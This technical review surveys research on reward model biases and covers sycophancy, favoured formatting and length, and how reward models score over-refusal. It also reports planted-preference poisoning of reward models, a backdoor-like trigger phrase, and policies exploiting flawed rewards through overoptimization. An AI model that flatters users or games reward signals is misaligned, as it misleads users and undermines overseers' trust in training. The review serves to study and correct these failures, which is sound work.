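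Reward models' scores also depend partly on which chat model an answer resembles. Fein and colleagues measured how likely each answer was under one of ten chat models compared with the other nine, and correlated the result with the reward. All five reward models favored text typical of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Across all ten chat models, the average absolute correlation was about 0.1, or roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks. The effect on a single choice is small, but a developer who uses such a reward model to select from many models' answers would slightly favor one company's style throughout the dataset.

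The order of options in a question also affected the scores. The OpenAssistant model was more accurate when the correct option was listed last than when it was listed first, by 37 points on math questions. The newer models mostly favored the first option. For Skywork-V2-8B, the gap was 24 points on math but close to zero on the other tests.

### The linear correction

Fein and colleagues tried to remove each bias without retraining. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the conversation as a long list of numbers, the activation h. They averaged the activations for answers with a feature, subtracted the average for answers without it, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p for the feature. The correction removes the part of each activation that lies along p:

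$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

If the last step is a weighted sum, so that the score is w·h, the correction changes the score by −(w·p)(p·h). This cancels any bonus or penalty the reward model attaches to the direction p, including any justified part.

The table shows the biases before and after correction. The columns for padding and hedging give the change, in percentage points, in how often a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one. The order column gives the standard deviation of accuracy, also in points, as the correct option moves between positions A and D in multiple-choice math questions. The last column gives the rate, before correction, of favoring answers that agree with a user who is wrong.

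| Reward model | Padding | Hedging | Answer order | Sides with wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-8B (based on Llama) | −7.5 → −5.5 | −27.1 → −0.8 | 7.6 → 7.7 | 31% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | −13.9 → −3.1 | −23.1 → −1.8 | 7.8 → 6.4 | 24% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | −11.8 → −3.0 | −30.6 → +1.5 | 17.2 → 16.0 | 43% |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | −25.0 → −6.4 | −22.6 → −0.5 | 10.8 → 7.9 | 58% |
| OpenAssistant | +34.2 → +0.8 | −9.4 → +3.6 | 27.7 → 4.3 | 63% |

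The correction nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging and greatly reduced the length bias in four of the five models. Fein and colleagues also classify answer order as correctable, but only the OpenAssistant model improved greatly on it. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point.

The same method did not fix sycophancy, because agreeing with the user is sometimes correct. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the correction reduced how often Skywork's Qwen3 8B model agreed with a wrong user from 37% to 16%. But when the user was right and the reward model had been wrong, how often it accepted the user's answer also fell, from 57% to 17%. For Ai2's model on math, the correction raised agreement with wrong users from 76% to 89%. Fein and colleagues also class model style as resistant to correction, because no single direction captures it. They suspect that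 in such cases a correction shifts the bias to a correlated feature, which passing an audit would not rule out.

Whether a correction seems to work depends on the test. An earlier method, which adjusts scores for length across all prompts together, reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 when prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, the average was 0.12, slightly higher than the 0.10 without correction. The linear correction reduced the same-prompt average to 0.04. Best-of-N selection compares only answers to the same prompt, so an audit that pools prompts can miss a length bias that still affects which answers are selected.

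### Where the preferences come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues searched 2,500 examples from the Skywork training data for the source of the biases. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, human labelers preferred that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time. Even a modest imbalance like this can teach the reward model to favor the feature.

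In ordinary data, jargon may accompany real expertise. When answers were rewritten to add jargon and little else, people liked it less than the training labels would suggest, but the reward models still favored it. Training the reward models further on pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost reduced their disagreement with people by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness. For list structure and sycophancy, where the reward models had not been more biased than people, the same training overcorrected and raised disagreement by about 4 or 5 points.

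### How reward models score refusals

An audit of refusals needs both safe and unsafe prompts, because a reward model that favored every refusal would do perfectly on the unsafe prompts and fail only on the safe ones. *RewardAnything* describes XSTest as having 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts for comparison.

*RewardBench* (2024), the predecessor of RewardBench 2, reports these directions separately. One of the leading models on the benchmark, Starling-RM-34B, chose correctly on 97% of prompts that called for a refusal and 94% of those that called for an answer. On another set of prompts that a model should not answer, it chose correctly 62% of the time and favored compliance in the rest. Several other leading models scored 57% to 64% on that set.

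*RewardBench 2*, the newer benchmark, is less informative about excessive refusal. In its safety section, Malik and colleagues set one correct refusal against three answers that comply, so a reward model that always ranked refusals first would score 100%. Leading models score between 88% and 97%. *RM-Bench* tests for both excessive refusal and compliance with dangerous requests. For prompts that only sound alarming, the wrong answers are overcautious refusals written by GPT-4o, and for dangerous prompts, they come from a version of Llama without safety training.

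Tests that offer only refusal or compliance also leave out the responses in between. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave five reward models and a GPT-4o judge five possible responses to each request: a flat refusal, a refusal with reasons, a redirection to a safer topic, partial compliance (general information without usable details) and full compliance. On 45 innocuous requests, such as one for classic jokes, most of the reward models favored full or partial compliance for benign users and refusals for users who stated a malicious purpose. This suggests that the models respond to context as well as to alarming words.

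The reward models differed in how they ranked responses to 440 requests that sounded harmful. Two of them, QRM-Gemma and a Tulu model from Ai2, ranked full compliance first even when the user's purpose was malicious. QRM-Gemma scores 96% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, so a good score on one refusal test did not predict the ranking on another. However, Zheng and colleagues' definition of full compliance includes "maintaining ethical standards", so their compliant answers may be milder than the benchmark's. The reward models often ranked partial compliance last, although the 480 people in Zheng and colleagues' user study preferred it to every kind of refusal.

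Training on safety preferences can change how a reward model treats refusals. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared an OpenAssistant reward model before and after its developers added 160,800 of Anthropic's preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness to the training data. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each answer for 19 features, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to the score. The effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to +2.09 points, and the reward for refusing also rose. The regression assigns refusal one value across all prompts, so it cannot show how much of that increase applies to refusals of harmless requests.

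The retrained model agreed with the human labels on 74% of pairs, up from 57%. It still disagreed on 26%, including 8% that the earlier version had ranked as people did. Disagreement was more likely when the answer people had rejected was harmless, as one would expect if the model had learned to reward harmlessness too broadly. But some of the labels were probably wrong. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs where both versions disagreed with it, compared with 86% of those where both agreed.

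Some recent projects use a separate judge for refusals. On harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages a Skywork reward model's score with a score from GPT-5-mini, which checks only for refusals. *WildReward* (2026), which derives rewards from users' reactions, uses a language model to sort refusals into justified and unjustified. Frustrated users may complain the same way about both, so training on complaints alone would teach a reward model to penalize justified refusals too.

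### From scores to trained behavior

None of these measurements shows whether a policy will exploit a bias. Wang and colleagues point out that a policy may never produce some of the text that Skywork-V2-8B overrates. None of the answers they sampled from six open models had triple spacing, while about 1.6% contained an unsourced quotation from a named official or agency and 15% contained a claim to have run a search. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what appears in the rollouts, so a small bonus for false claims of having searched could do more damage than a large one for triple spacing. Malik and colleagues found a similar limit in benchmark scores, which predicted the results of best-of-N selection well, with a correlation of 0.87, but those of reinforcement learning poorly.

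Comparing reward models with human judgments also cannot reveal a flaw that people share. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested disagreed with people on only about 15% of the pairs for list structure, but this does not show that the lists made the answers better. The problem is more serious for refusals. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, participants playing malicious users also reacted best to full compliance. A reward model trained on such ratings would favor helping with harmful requests, and an audit that used the same ratings as its standard would find no error.

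## Experiments with a single round: from biased reward to biased model

An audit can show that a reward model overrates bold text, but testing whether a policy then writes more of it requires a training run. The cleanest experiments introduce a known flaw into the preference data, then measure how it affects the reward model and, in turn, the policy.

### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

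Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers scored by GPT-4, and deleted those that contained the format under study. They then added a few pairs of their own, in which the winning answer had the format and the losing answer was the same text without it, so the only thing a reward model could learn from these pairs was to prefer the format. They trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it on 200 pairs per format that differed only in the format. A reward model with no preference would choose the formatted version half the time.

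| Share of planted pairs | Chooses bold version | Chooses list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

In a dataset of this size, 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs, yet they raised the preference for lists by 20 points. The deletion probably helped, because it left no other pairs in which only one answer had the format. In ordinary data, some such pairs would favor the answer without it, so the same number of planted pairs would probably have a smaller effect.

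The reward model trained without planted pairs still leaned slightly toward bold text, preferring it in 57.5% of the 200 test pairs. That is only about two standard errors above an even split. If the lean is real, it may come from the reward model's starting point, the Llama 3 chat model, which often uses bold text.

The team next planted both formats at once (0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs). The resulting reward model chose bold 83% of the time and lists 80%. Best-of-N selection with this reward model had a moderate effect. Llama 3 8B's chat version used bold text in 42.8% of its answers and lists in 57.1%, and these shares rose to 51.9% and 64.4% when the reward model picked the best of 256 answers. If bold text alone had decided the choice, and every prompt had been equally likely to produce it, picking the best of 8 would already have raised the bold share to 99%. Most of the selection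 therefore depended on factors other than bold text.

Training had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues started with an SFT model that almost never used bold text and trained it on 60,000 prompts with three methods. For offline DPO, they sampled all the answers from the starting model. For iterative DPO, they split the prompts into three rounds, sampled new answers from the latest policy in each, and updated the reference model. The third method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), the RL algorithm long used for RLHF. The last column gives the win rate, statistically adjusted for length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with reference answers.

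| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

These figures allow a rough check of the theory that each equal push multiplies the odds of a trait by the same factor. Offline DPO multiplied the odds of a list by 2.2, and the first iterative round had about the same effect with a third of the prompts. Three such pushes would multiply the odds by about 10.6, but the measured factor was 3.4, so the odds grew as predicted but more slowly than the ideal formula implies. Iterative DPO also changed both the source of the answers and the reference model, so the experiment does not show which mattered more.

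A developer who watched only the win rate would have seen steady progress. Some of that progress may reflect formatting, because GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 80% of otherwise identical pairs and the plain version in 1%, with ties in the rest. Formatting can be heavy even without the planted pairs. Another project had trained the same SFT model with iterative DPO and an untampered reward model, and its policy used bold text in 41.5% of answers and lists in 48.7%.

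Length bias is the older example of the same process. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023) investigated the correlation between length and reward in RLHF. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as an example of overoptimization in which models learn only to write longer answers. Preference data still commonly favors longer answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the answers preferred by users of the public comparison site Chatbot Arena averaged 192 words, against 160 for the rejected ones. For GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval, the averages were 325 and 239. But newer reward models may not favor length, since the four that Fein and colleagues audited gave padded math answers lower scores. A policy trained with one of those might become too brief on such questions.

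### When the reward favors a user's false belief

Sycophancy is harder to introduce without also rewarding correct answers, because agreeing with a user is often correct. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. They also found that answers matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be chosen in preference comparisons, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Many later papers therefore treated preference training as the main cause of sycophancy.

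Shapira and colleagues work out when that would be true. If the KL penalty is strong enough, agreement with a false belief grows when agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Whether the labels produce such a gap depends on a statistic of the mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees and the other corrects:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correct}} \mid x)}{1-P(y_{\text{agree}} \succ y_{\text{correct}} \mid x)}\right]$$

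If the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns them exactly, agreement earns the higher average reward if and only if B is positive. Agreement can win most comparisons and still earn the lower average reward. Suppose that 95% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 5% win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement then wins 57% of all comparisons, but B is slightly negative because the worst 5% of answers lower the average so much.

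They tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's previous answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three open reward models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters then scored the answers. The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

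This measurement predicted the effect of selection. When a separate SFT policy answered the same questions, best-of-N raised the rate of sycophantic answers on the prompts where the reward favored agreement and lowered it on the others. A PPO-trained version of that policy was also more sycophantic than the original. One weakness is that the two sets of instructions may have produced answers that differed in style as well as in conclusion. The same pattern would appear if the reward models gave higher scores to an encouraging tone and agreeing answers tended to have one.

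On most prompts, the correction received the higher reward. Preference training could raise or lower sycophancy overall, depending on the mix of prompts and the reward model.

### What preference training did in open pipelines

Both outcomes occur in practice. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on successive checkpoints of Olmo 3, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, and Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 project that post-trained Meta's Llama 3.1. The first test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a math or medical question after a rebuttal. The second measures how often it agrees with the user's stated opinions, where 50% is neutral. The third scores personal advice for excessive validation, evasiveness and acceptance of the user's premises. Each cell shows the rate for the base model, after SFT, and after DPO or a related method.

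| Test | SmolLM3 3B | Olmo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer | 66 → 53 → 48% | 78 → 61 → 64% | 59 → 51 → 45% |
| Agrees with opinion | 71 → 92 → 92% | 72 → 80 → 82% | 72 → 85 → 92% |
| Sycophantic advice | 41 → 77 → 74% | 53 → 84 → 88% | 48 → 75 → 74% |

The preference stage raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. SFT raised the score for personal advice by 27 to 35 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause, noting that the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training.

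Other reward models could still be responsible. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the SFT text came from frontier models that had themselves been through preference training. A flaw in another company's reward signal could therefore enter the pipeline at the SFT stage. They cannot test this with their data because the training recipes of those frontier models are secret.

Blank and colleagues report a much larger effect of preference training on one of the same models, Olmo 3 7B. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, followed by 11 kinds of pushback. Olmo gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. Yang and colleagues found 61% and 64%. Their rebuttals escalated from simple disagreement to arguments with citations, so the SFT model already gave in most of the time, which left less room for an increase.

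However, both studies found that DPO increased this behavior in Olmo 3 and reduced it in Tülu 3. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, also found that DPO reduced it in Tülu 3, and that it increased at every stage in Olmo 2.

Blank and colleagues trace the difference to the models that wrote the preference pairs. In half of Olmo 3's data, answers from Qwen3 32B always beat those from Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic on their test. Training on that half alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 12% for the SFT model. When they swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answers won, the rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 such pairings of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Tülu 3 also became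 more than twice as sycophantic when they retrained it on pairs from the two Qwen models.

A developer reading the text would have found almost no warning. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving up a right answer. The flaw is the rule of always preferring the larger model's answer, which can reward even habits not visible in any single answer.

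Yao and colleagues give another reason to distrust simple measures such as how often a model changes its answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a user's suggestion, and compared the model's probabilities for the correct answer and the suggested one. The model changes its answer only if the suggestion shifts the log-odds between the two by more than the correct answer's lead. A shift of 2 overturns a lead of 1 but not a lead of 3. Post-training multiplied the models' leads by 2 to 20, so a trained model could change its answer less often even though the suggestion shifted its log-odds just as much.

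They also found that two kinds of sycophancy arise at different stages. Base models were already influenced by a claim in the prompt, more so if a professor made it. But they mostly kept their answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained model they tested changed its answer after this reply more often than its base model did. This increase was already present after SFT, and in Tülu 3 the SFT checkpoint changed its answer most often.

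In Yang and colleagues' tests, Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during the final RL stage, a larger increase than in SFT or DPO. They describe this stage as training with verifiable rewards, but Qwen3 32B graded the chat answers. Its grades are a plausible cause of the increase, although nobody has tested this by removing them.

A judge's instructions can make a model trained on its rewards more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, searched 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make an AI judge reward sycophancy, such as empathy and social harmony. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using rubrics that either emphasized or suppressed each value. After 1,000 steps, models trained with the emphasizing rubrics agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often. The effect was small even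 for values chosen to produce it, and values chosen at random moved the rate in both directions.

### The same flaw under different training methods

SFT doesn't use losing answers, so a model trained this way might not learn a flaw that exists only in the contrast between two answers. Blank and colleagues tested this by training Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint on only the winning answers from the preference data. Sycophantic agreement rose by less than half as much as under DPO. Six other methods that use both good and bad answers raised it at least as much as DPO.

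Shuieh and colleagues planted misleading patterns that were visible in the training text, and SFT was the more vulnerable method for some of them. They trained Llama chat models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of examples had a misleading pattern. They compared SFT, DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from answers individually labeled as good or bad. The table shows average accuracy on ordinary test questions, first with 10% contamination and then with 90%.

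| Task and planted pattern | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions: good answer is "no answer" | 47 → 11% | 31 → 20% | 31 → 28% |
| Document questions: answer is late in the text | 44 → 32% | 30 → 29% | 31 → 30% |
| Document questions: good answer has a date | 40 → 42% | 30 → 32% | 31 → 30% |
| Document questions: good answer has a set word | 47 → 47% | 31 → 31% | 31 → 31% |
| Math: correct result is from 1 to 5 | 54 → 64% | 80 → 75% | 79 → 78% |
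| Math: good answer has a common word | 55 → 57% | 80 → 81% | 78 → 78% |
| Writing with a three-word vocabulary | 39 → 33% | 38 → 40% | 40 → 37% |

Two further writing tasks were too hard to be informative, with SFT scoring zero throughout. The clearest result is in the first row, where models trained by SFT on "no answer" learned to say it even when the document contained the answer, which resembles excessive refusal. DPO results hardly changed. KTO results varied by model size in a way the average doesn't show, with accuracy falling from 30% to 7% in the 8-billion-parameter model but only from 34% to 31% in the largest.

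Shuieh and colleagues interpret SFT's low math scores as a sign that it is more susceptible to shortcuts in math. The table gives little support for this, because SFT's math accuracy rose when the planted pattern became more common. Something else about the SFT runs probably lowered the scores at both frequencies of the pattern. SFT made three passes through the data to DPO's one, and its learning rate was nearly seven times DPO's. These differences also weaken the comparison on document questions, since DPO may have been less affected by the pattern partly because it changed the model less.

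Accuracy is also an indirect measure of whether a model has learned a shortcut. A model that added an unnecessary date to every answer could still be right every time. Shuieh and colleagues did not count how often the planted words and dates appeared, so the models in the flat rows may still have learned to use them.

### Separating preference from error

Users may want some of these features. On Chatbot Arena, 39% of winning answers contained a list, compared with 32% of losing ones. If readers find lists useful, a policy that writes more of them has learned a real user preference.

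Planting a bias avoids this objection for the planted pairs, because the experimenters set those labels themselves, but it does not show which naturally occurring preferences are mistaken. Removing the formatting from real answers isolates its effect. However, Zhang and colleagues judge the result against an even split, which assumes that formatting has no value, even though bold text can make a long answer easier to read. Human judgments of the same pairs are a better standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues used them to distinguish jargon that reward models scored highly from jargon that people preferred.

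Another approach is to add the feature to the weaker answer and see whether the ranking flips. Zhang and colleagues give two examples in which GPT-4 ranked one answer below another, then ranked it higher once it had bold text or a list. In one example, both answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow, and the answer GPT-4 initially preferred was better only in its slightly more rigorous notation. Two examples cannot show how often this happens, but the method distinguishes a weak preference for bold text from one strong enough to override content.

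Sycophancy about facts can be checked against an external standard, because the user's claim is either right or wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used this standard to examine three datasets of human preferences. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The researchers then took the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the claim and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

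| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore legitimate, since it appears when the user is right. But a reward model trained on mostly valid claims could learn to reward agreement in general. And Chatbot Arena's voters favored agreement most strongly in a category where the user was wrong.

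Part of the difference may come from who does the labeling. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts will reward agreement more, because they share the misconceptions in those prompts. Chatbot Arena users judge answers to their own prompts, and the result for that dataset fits the conjecture. Community Alignment, by contrast, recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. The datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so a proper test would have prompt writers and independent labelers judge the same pairs of answers.

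Training on a genuine preference can still make a policy overuse the preferred feature. A vote for one answer with a list is little evidence of how many answers should have one, and a policy can add lists more easily than it can improve its reasoning. To find out whether training has overshot, a study would need to ask users to compare the trained policy's own answers with and without the feature. If they preferred the plain versions, the extra formatting would be an error.

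## Experiments with repeated rounds of preference training

Developers can correct the reward model between rounds of preference training, but any remaining flaw affects the policy again in the next round. Researchers have tested how these two effects combine over a few rounds, mostly with small models.

### Longer answers in self-rewarding training

In one of the first such experiments, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the model being trained judge its own answers. As described in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, they first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and on examples of how to grade an answer. The model then wrote four answers per prompt and graded each out of five. The team paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, trained the model on these pairs with DPO, and repeated the procedure, using the newly trained model as both the starting point and the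 judge for the next round.

| Model | Average answer length (characters) | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Judge's agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 1,092 | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one round of DPO | 1,552 | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds of DPO | 2,552 | 20.4% | 81.7% |

Answers became 42% longer in the first DPO round and another 64% longer in the second. The judge's growing agreement with people does not rule out that it favors long answers, because the people who ranked the answers may have favored them too.

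Some of the extra length may have been useful. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, team members also preferred the later models' answers more often. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the measured gains. They ran only one setup and had no comparison run with a fixed judge, so answers could have grown longer because the judge's preference for length increased or because the effect of a constant preference accumulated in the weights.

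Later experiments controlled answer length. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) includes a version of self-rewarding training that chooses the shorter answer when two scores are close. Average length stayed between 1,528 and 1,576 characters over four rounds. However, the judge's agreement with people fell from 63% to 61%, so a self-rewarding model does not always become a better judge.

Other corrections had less effect. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), answers averaged 1,709 characters after ordinary iterative DPO. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward reduced the average to 1,689, and adding a length term to the DPO loss reduced it to 1,613. The researchers set that term to the strength that performed best, so a stronger term might have shortened answers further.

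### Retraining the reward model on new answers

Wolf and colleagues tested whether fresh labels can correct a reward model before the policy exploits its errors. In place of people, they used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label all the preference pairs. They measured the policy's true performance as the average score the gold model gave its responses to 2,000 held-out instructions.

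The policy had 410 million parameters. The reward models trained on the gold model's labels had 70 million or 160 million, so they were much weaker than the gold model. In each of four rounds, the latest policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled the pairs, and a new reward model was trained on the labels. The team then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps. They repeated most setups with eight random seeds.

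The experiments used a β of 0.0001, which let the policy move very far from the SFT checkpoint. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats away. For comparison, best-of-16 selection moves a policy by at most 1.84 nats. In the fourth round, policies restarted from the SFT checkpoint kept a positive gold score even at these distances, so the new labels made the reward model harder to exploit.

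Pooling the preference data from all rounds gave the best results. Using only the latest pairs gave lower gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, however, the pool was four times as large as the latest batch. Using a sample from all the rounds, equal in size to one batch, did only slightly better than using the latest batch alone. This suggests that pooling helped mainly by providing more data and less by preserving older kinds of answers.

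Combining reward models was less effective than pooling their data. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or the weights of all the rounds' reward models did about as well as using only the newest one. By the fourth round with the larger models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to matching pooled data.

The starting policy also mattered. Policies that continued from the last checkpoint overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold score never exceeded zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though reinitialized policies that used the same data sampling method improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become so uniform that a better reward model had little to reinforce.

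The compromise of starting each round from a weighted average of the last round's initial and final weights gave steady gains on average. After four rounds it still performed worse than full reinitialization, and it didn't repair the most overoptimized runs. It worked better with larger reward models, probably because they caused less damage.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every variant. Other loops have also stopped improving early. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses the reward implied by a DPO-trained policy to label the next round's pairs. The policy's length-adjusted win rate fell in the third round. In a comparison loop with a language model as the judge and a policy based on Llama 3, it fell from 21.8% to 16.9% in that round. The researchers suspect that reusing prompts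 contributed to the decline.

Wolf and colleagues' design cannot reveal a flaw in the gold model. If the gold model overrated long answers, the small reward models would learn to do the same, the policy would write longer answers, and the gold score would rise. The narrowing gap shows that repeated labeling brings a reward model closer to the gold model. This is good evidence that more labels can correct errors caused by too little data, but not that they can correct flaws the gold model also has. The experiment also did not measure individual traits, and its cap of 256 tokens per answer would have limited any growth in length.

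### When a habit comes with better answers

Preference labels can introduce a flaw even when the judge that produced them has none. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) demonstrated this in *Alignment Tampering* with a policy that wrote good answers containing the word "AI" and bad answers without it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of answers generated by GPT-4.1-mini. The answers in one set were accurate and safe, and used the word in nearly every sentence. Those in the other set told users to do harmful things and never used the word. In their main experiment, the model learned to use the word mostly when the prompt contained the phrase "can you".

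The policy wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. In 41.21% of the pairs, only the preferred answer used the word "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Yet when GPT-4.1 compared two versions of nearly the same answer, it preferred the one without "AI" 79% of the time. Twenty people who judged answers to 1,000 of the prompts produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%.

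The judges correctly preferred the better answers, but the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels also learned to reward the word "AI". On new pairs with similar content, it scored the version containing "AI" higher 77% of the time. Training the policy with PPO or DPO raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to about 100%.

The phrase "can you" worked like a backdoor trigger, so Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with a habit that did not depend on any phrase. They then applied best-of-N selection with a reward model trained on the new policy's answers. The last column below gives the rate expected if selection always chose an answer containing the word when one was available, assuming every prompt was equally likely to produce such an answer.

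| N | Answers with the word | Rate if the word alone decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

Selection for quality therefore spread the word almost as fast as deliberate selection for the word would have done. No hidden trigger was necessary.

Hahm and colleagues also tried four reward models from other groups, including Skywork-V2-8B, that did not favor the word "AI". In pairs with similar content, these models scored the version with "AI" higher only 13% to 30% of the time, so an audit with counterfactual pairs would have found no bonus for the word. Best-of-N selection with these models still increased the word's frequency, because the policy's answers with the word were better in other ways. In the theory's terms, the bonus b was negative, but answers with the trait still scored higher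 overall.

The effect weakened as the difference in quality shrank. When answers with the word were only slightly better than the others, best-of-16 selection raised their share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds were about equally good, the share did not rise.

All of these correlations were engineered. In the main experiment the contrast was extreme because the answers without "AI" were deliberately harmful. Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether such a policy would arise in ordinary training. A habit can also correlate with quality without anyone planning it. In Olmo 3's preference data, for example, the larger Qwen model supplied the winning answers and was also far more sycophantic. But those answers came from other models, so they are not evidence that a policy's own answers would create the same problem.

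### Passing the habit to a different policy

In the experiments so far, the policy already used the word in its best answers. Hahm and colleagues next tested whether the preference data could pass this habit to policies that lacked it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary conversations, trained a reward model from each on the original policy's preference pairs, and then ran PPO.

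At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, the share of answers containing the word had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for the Qwen model and from 11.0% to 15.0% for the Llama model. With 500 test prompts, the Llama increase is about two standard errors. Both increases are far smaller than the original policy's, perhaps because the new policies could write good answers without the word. Still, the Qwen result shows that old preference data can pass a habit on to a replacement policy.

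A small share of habit-promoting pairs can be enough to amplify the habit. Hahm and colleagues mixed pairs in which only the preferred response used the word "AI" into ordinary HH-RLHF data, at shares of 0%, 3% and 5%. At 5%, best-of-N selection amplified the word to a level comparable with the original dataset.

This 5% is not a general safety threshold, because Zhang and colleagues changed a reward model's preference for lists with only 0.14% planted pairs, after removing other examples of the format. They measured the reward model's choices directly, while Hahm and colleagues looked for an effect on selected answers.

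### Five rounds of retraining

Hahm and colleagues then tested whether repeated retraining would remove the habit. After each round, the best checkpoint answered 2,560 new prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked the answers as before. The team added the new pairs to the old ones, trained a new reward model on the whole pool, and restarted PPO from the initial policy. The same combination of pooled data and reinitialization worked best for Wolf and colleagues.

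Use of the word grew in the second and third rounds much as it had in the first. It grew more slowly in the fourth round and much more slowly in the fifth. But the win rate also improved more slowly in the fifth round, so the smaller increase in the habit came with a smaller gain in quality.

The changes in the pool help explain the delay. The last column gives approximate counts, calculated from the reported shares and the number of prompts.

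| Round | Both answers have the word | Only the winner has it | Number of pairs in which only the winner has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 41.2% | 2,110 |
| 2 | 34.4% | 28.5% | 2,190 |
| 3 | 49.7% | 22.5% | 2,300 |
| 4 | 59.4% | 18.3% | 2,340 |
| 5 | 64.5% | 16.9% | 2,590 |

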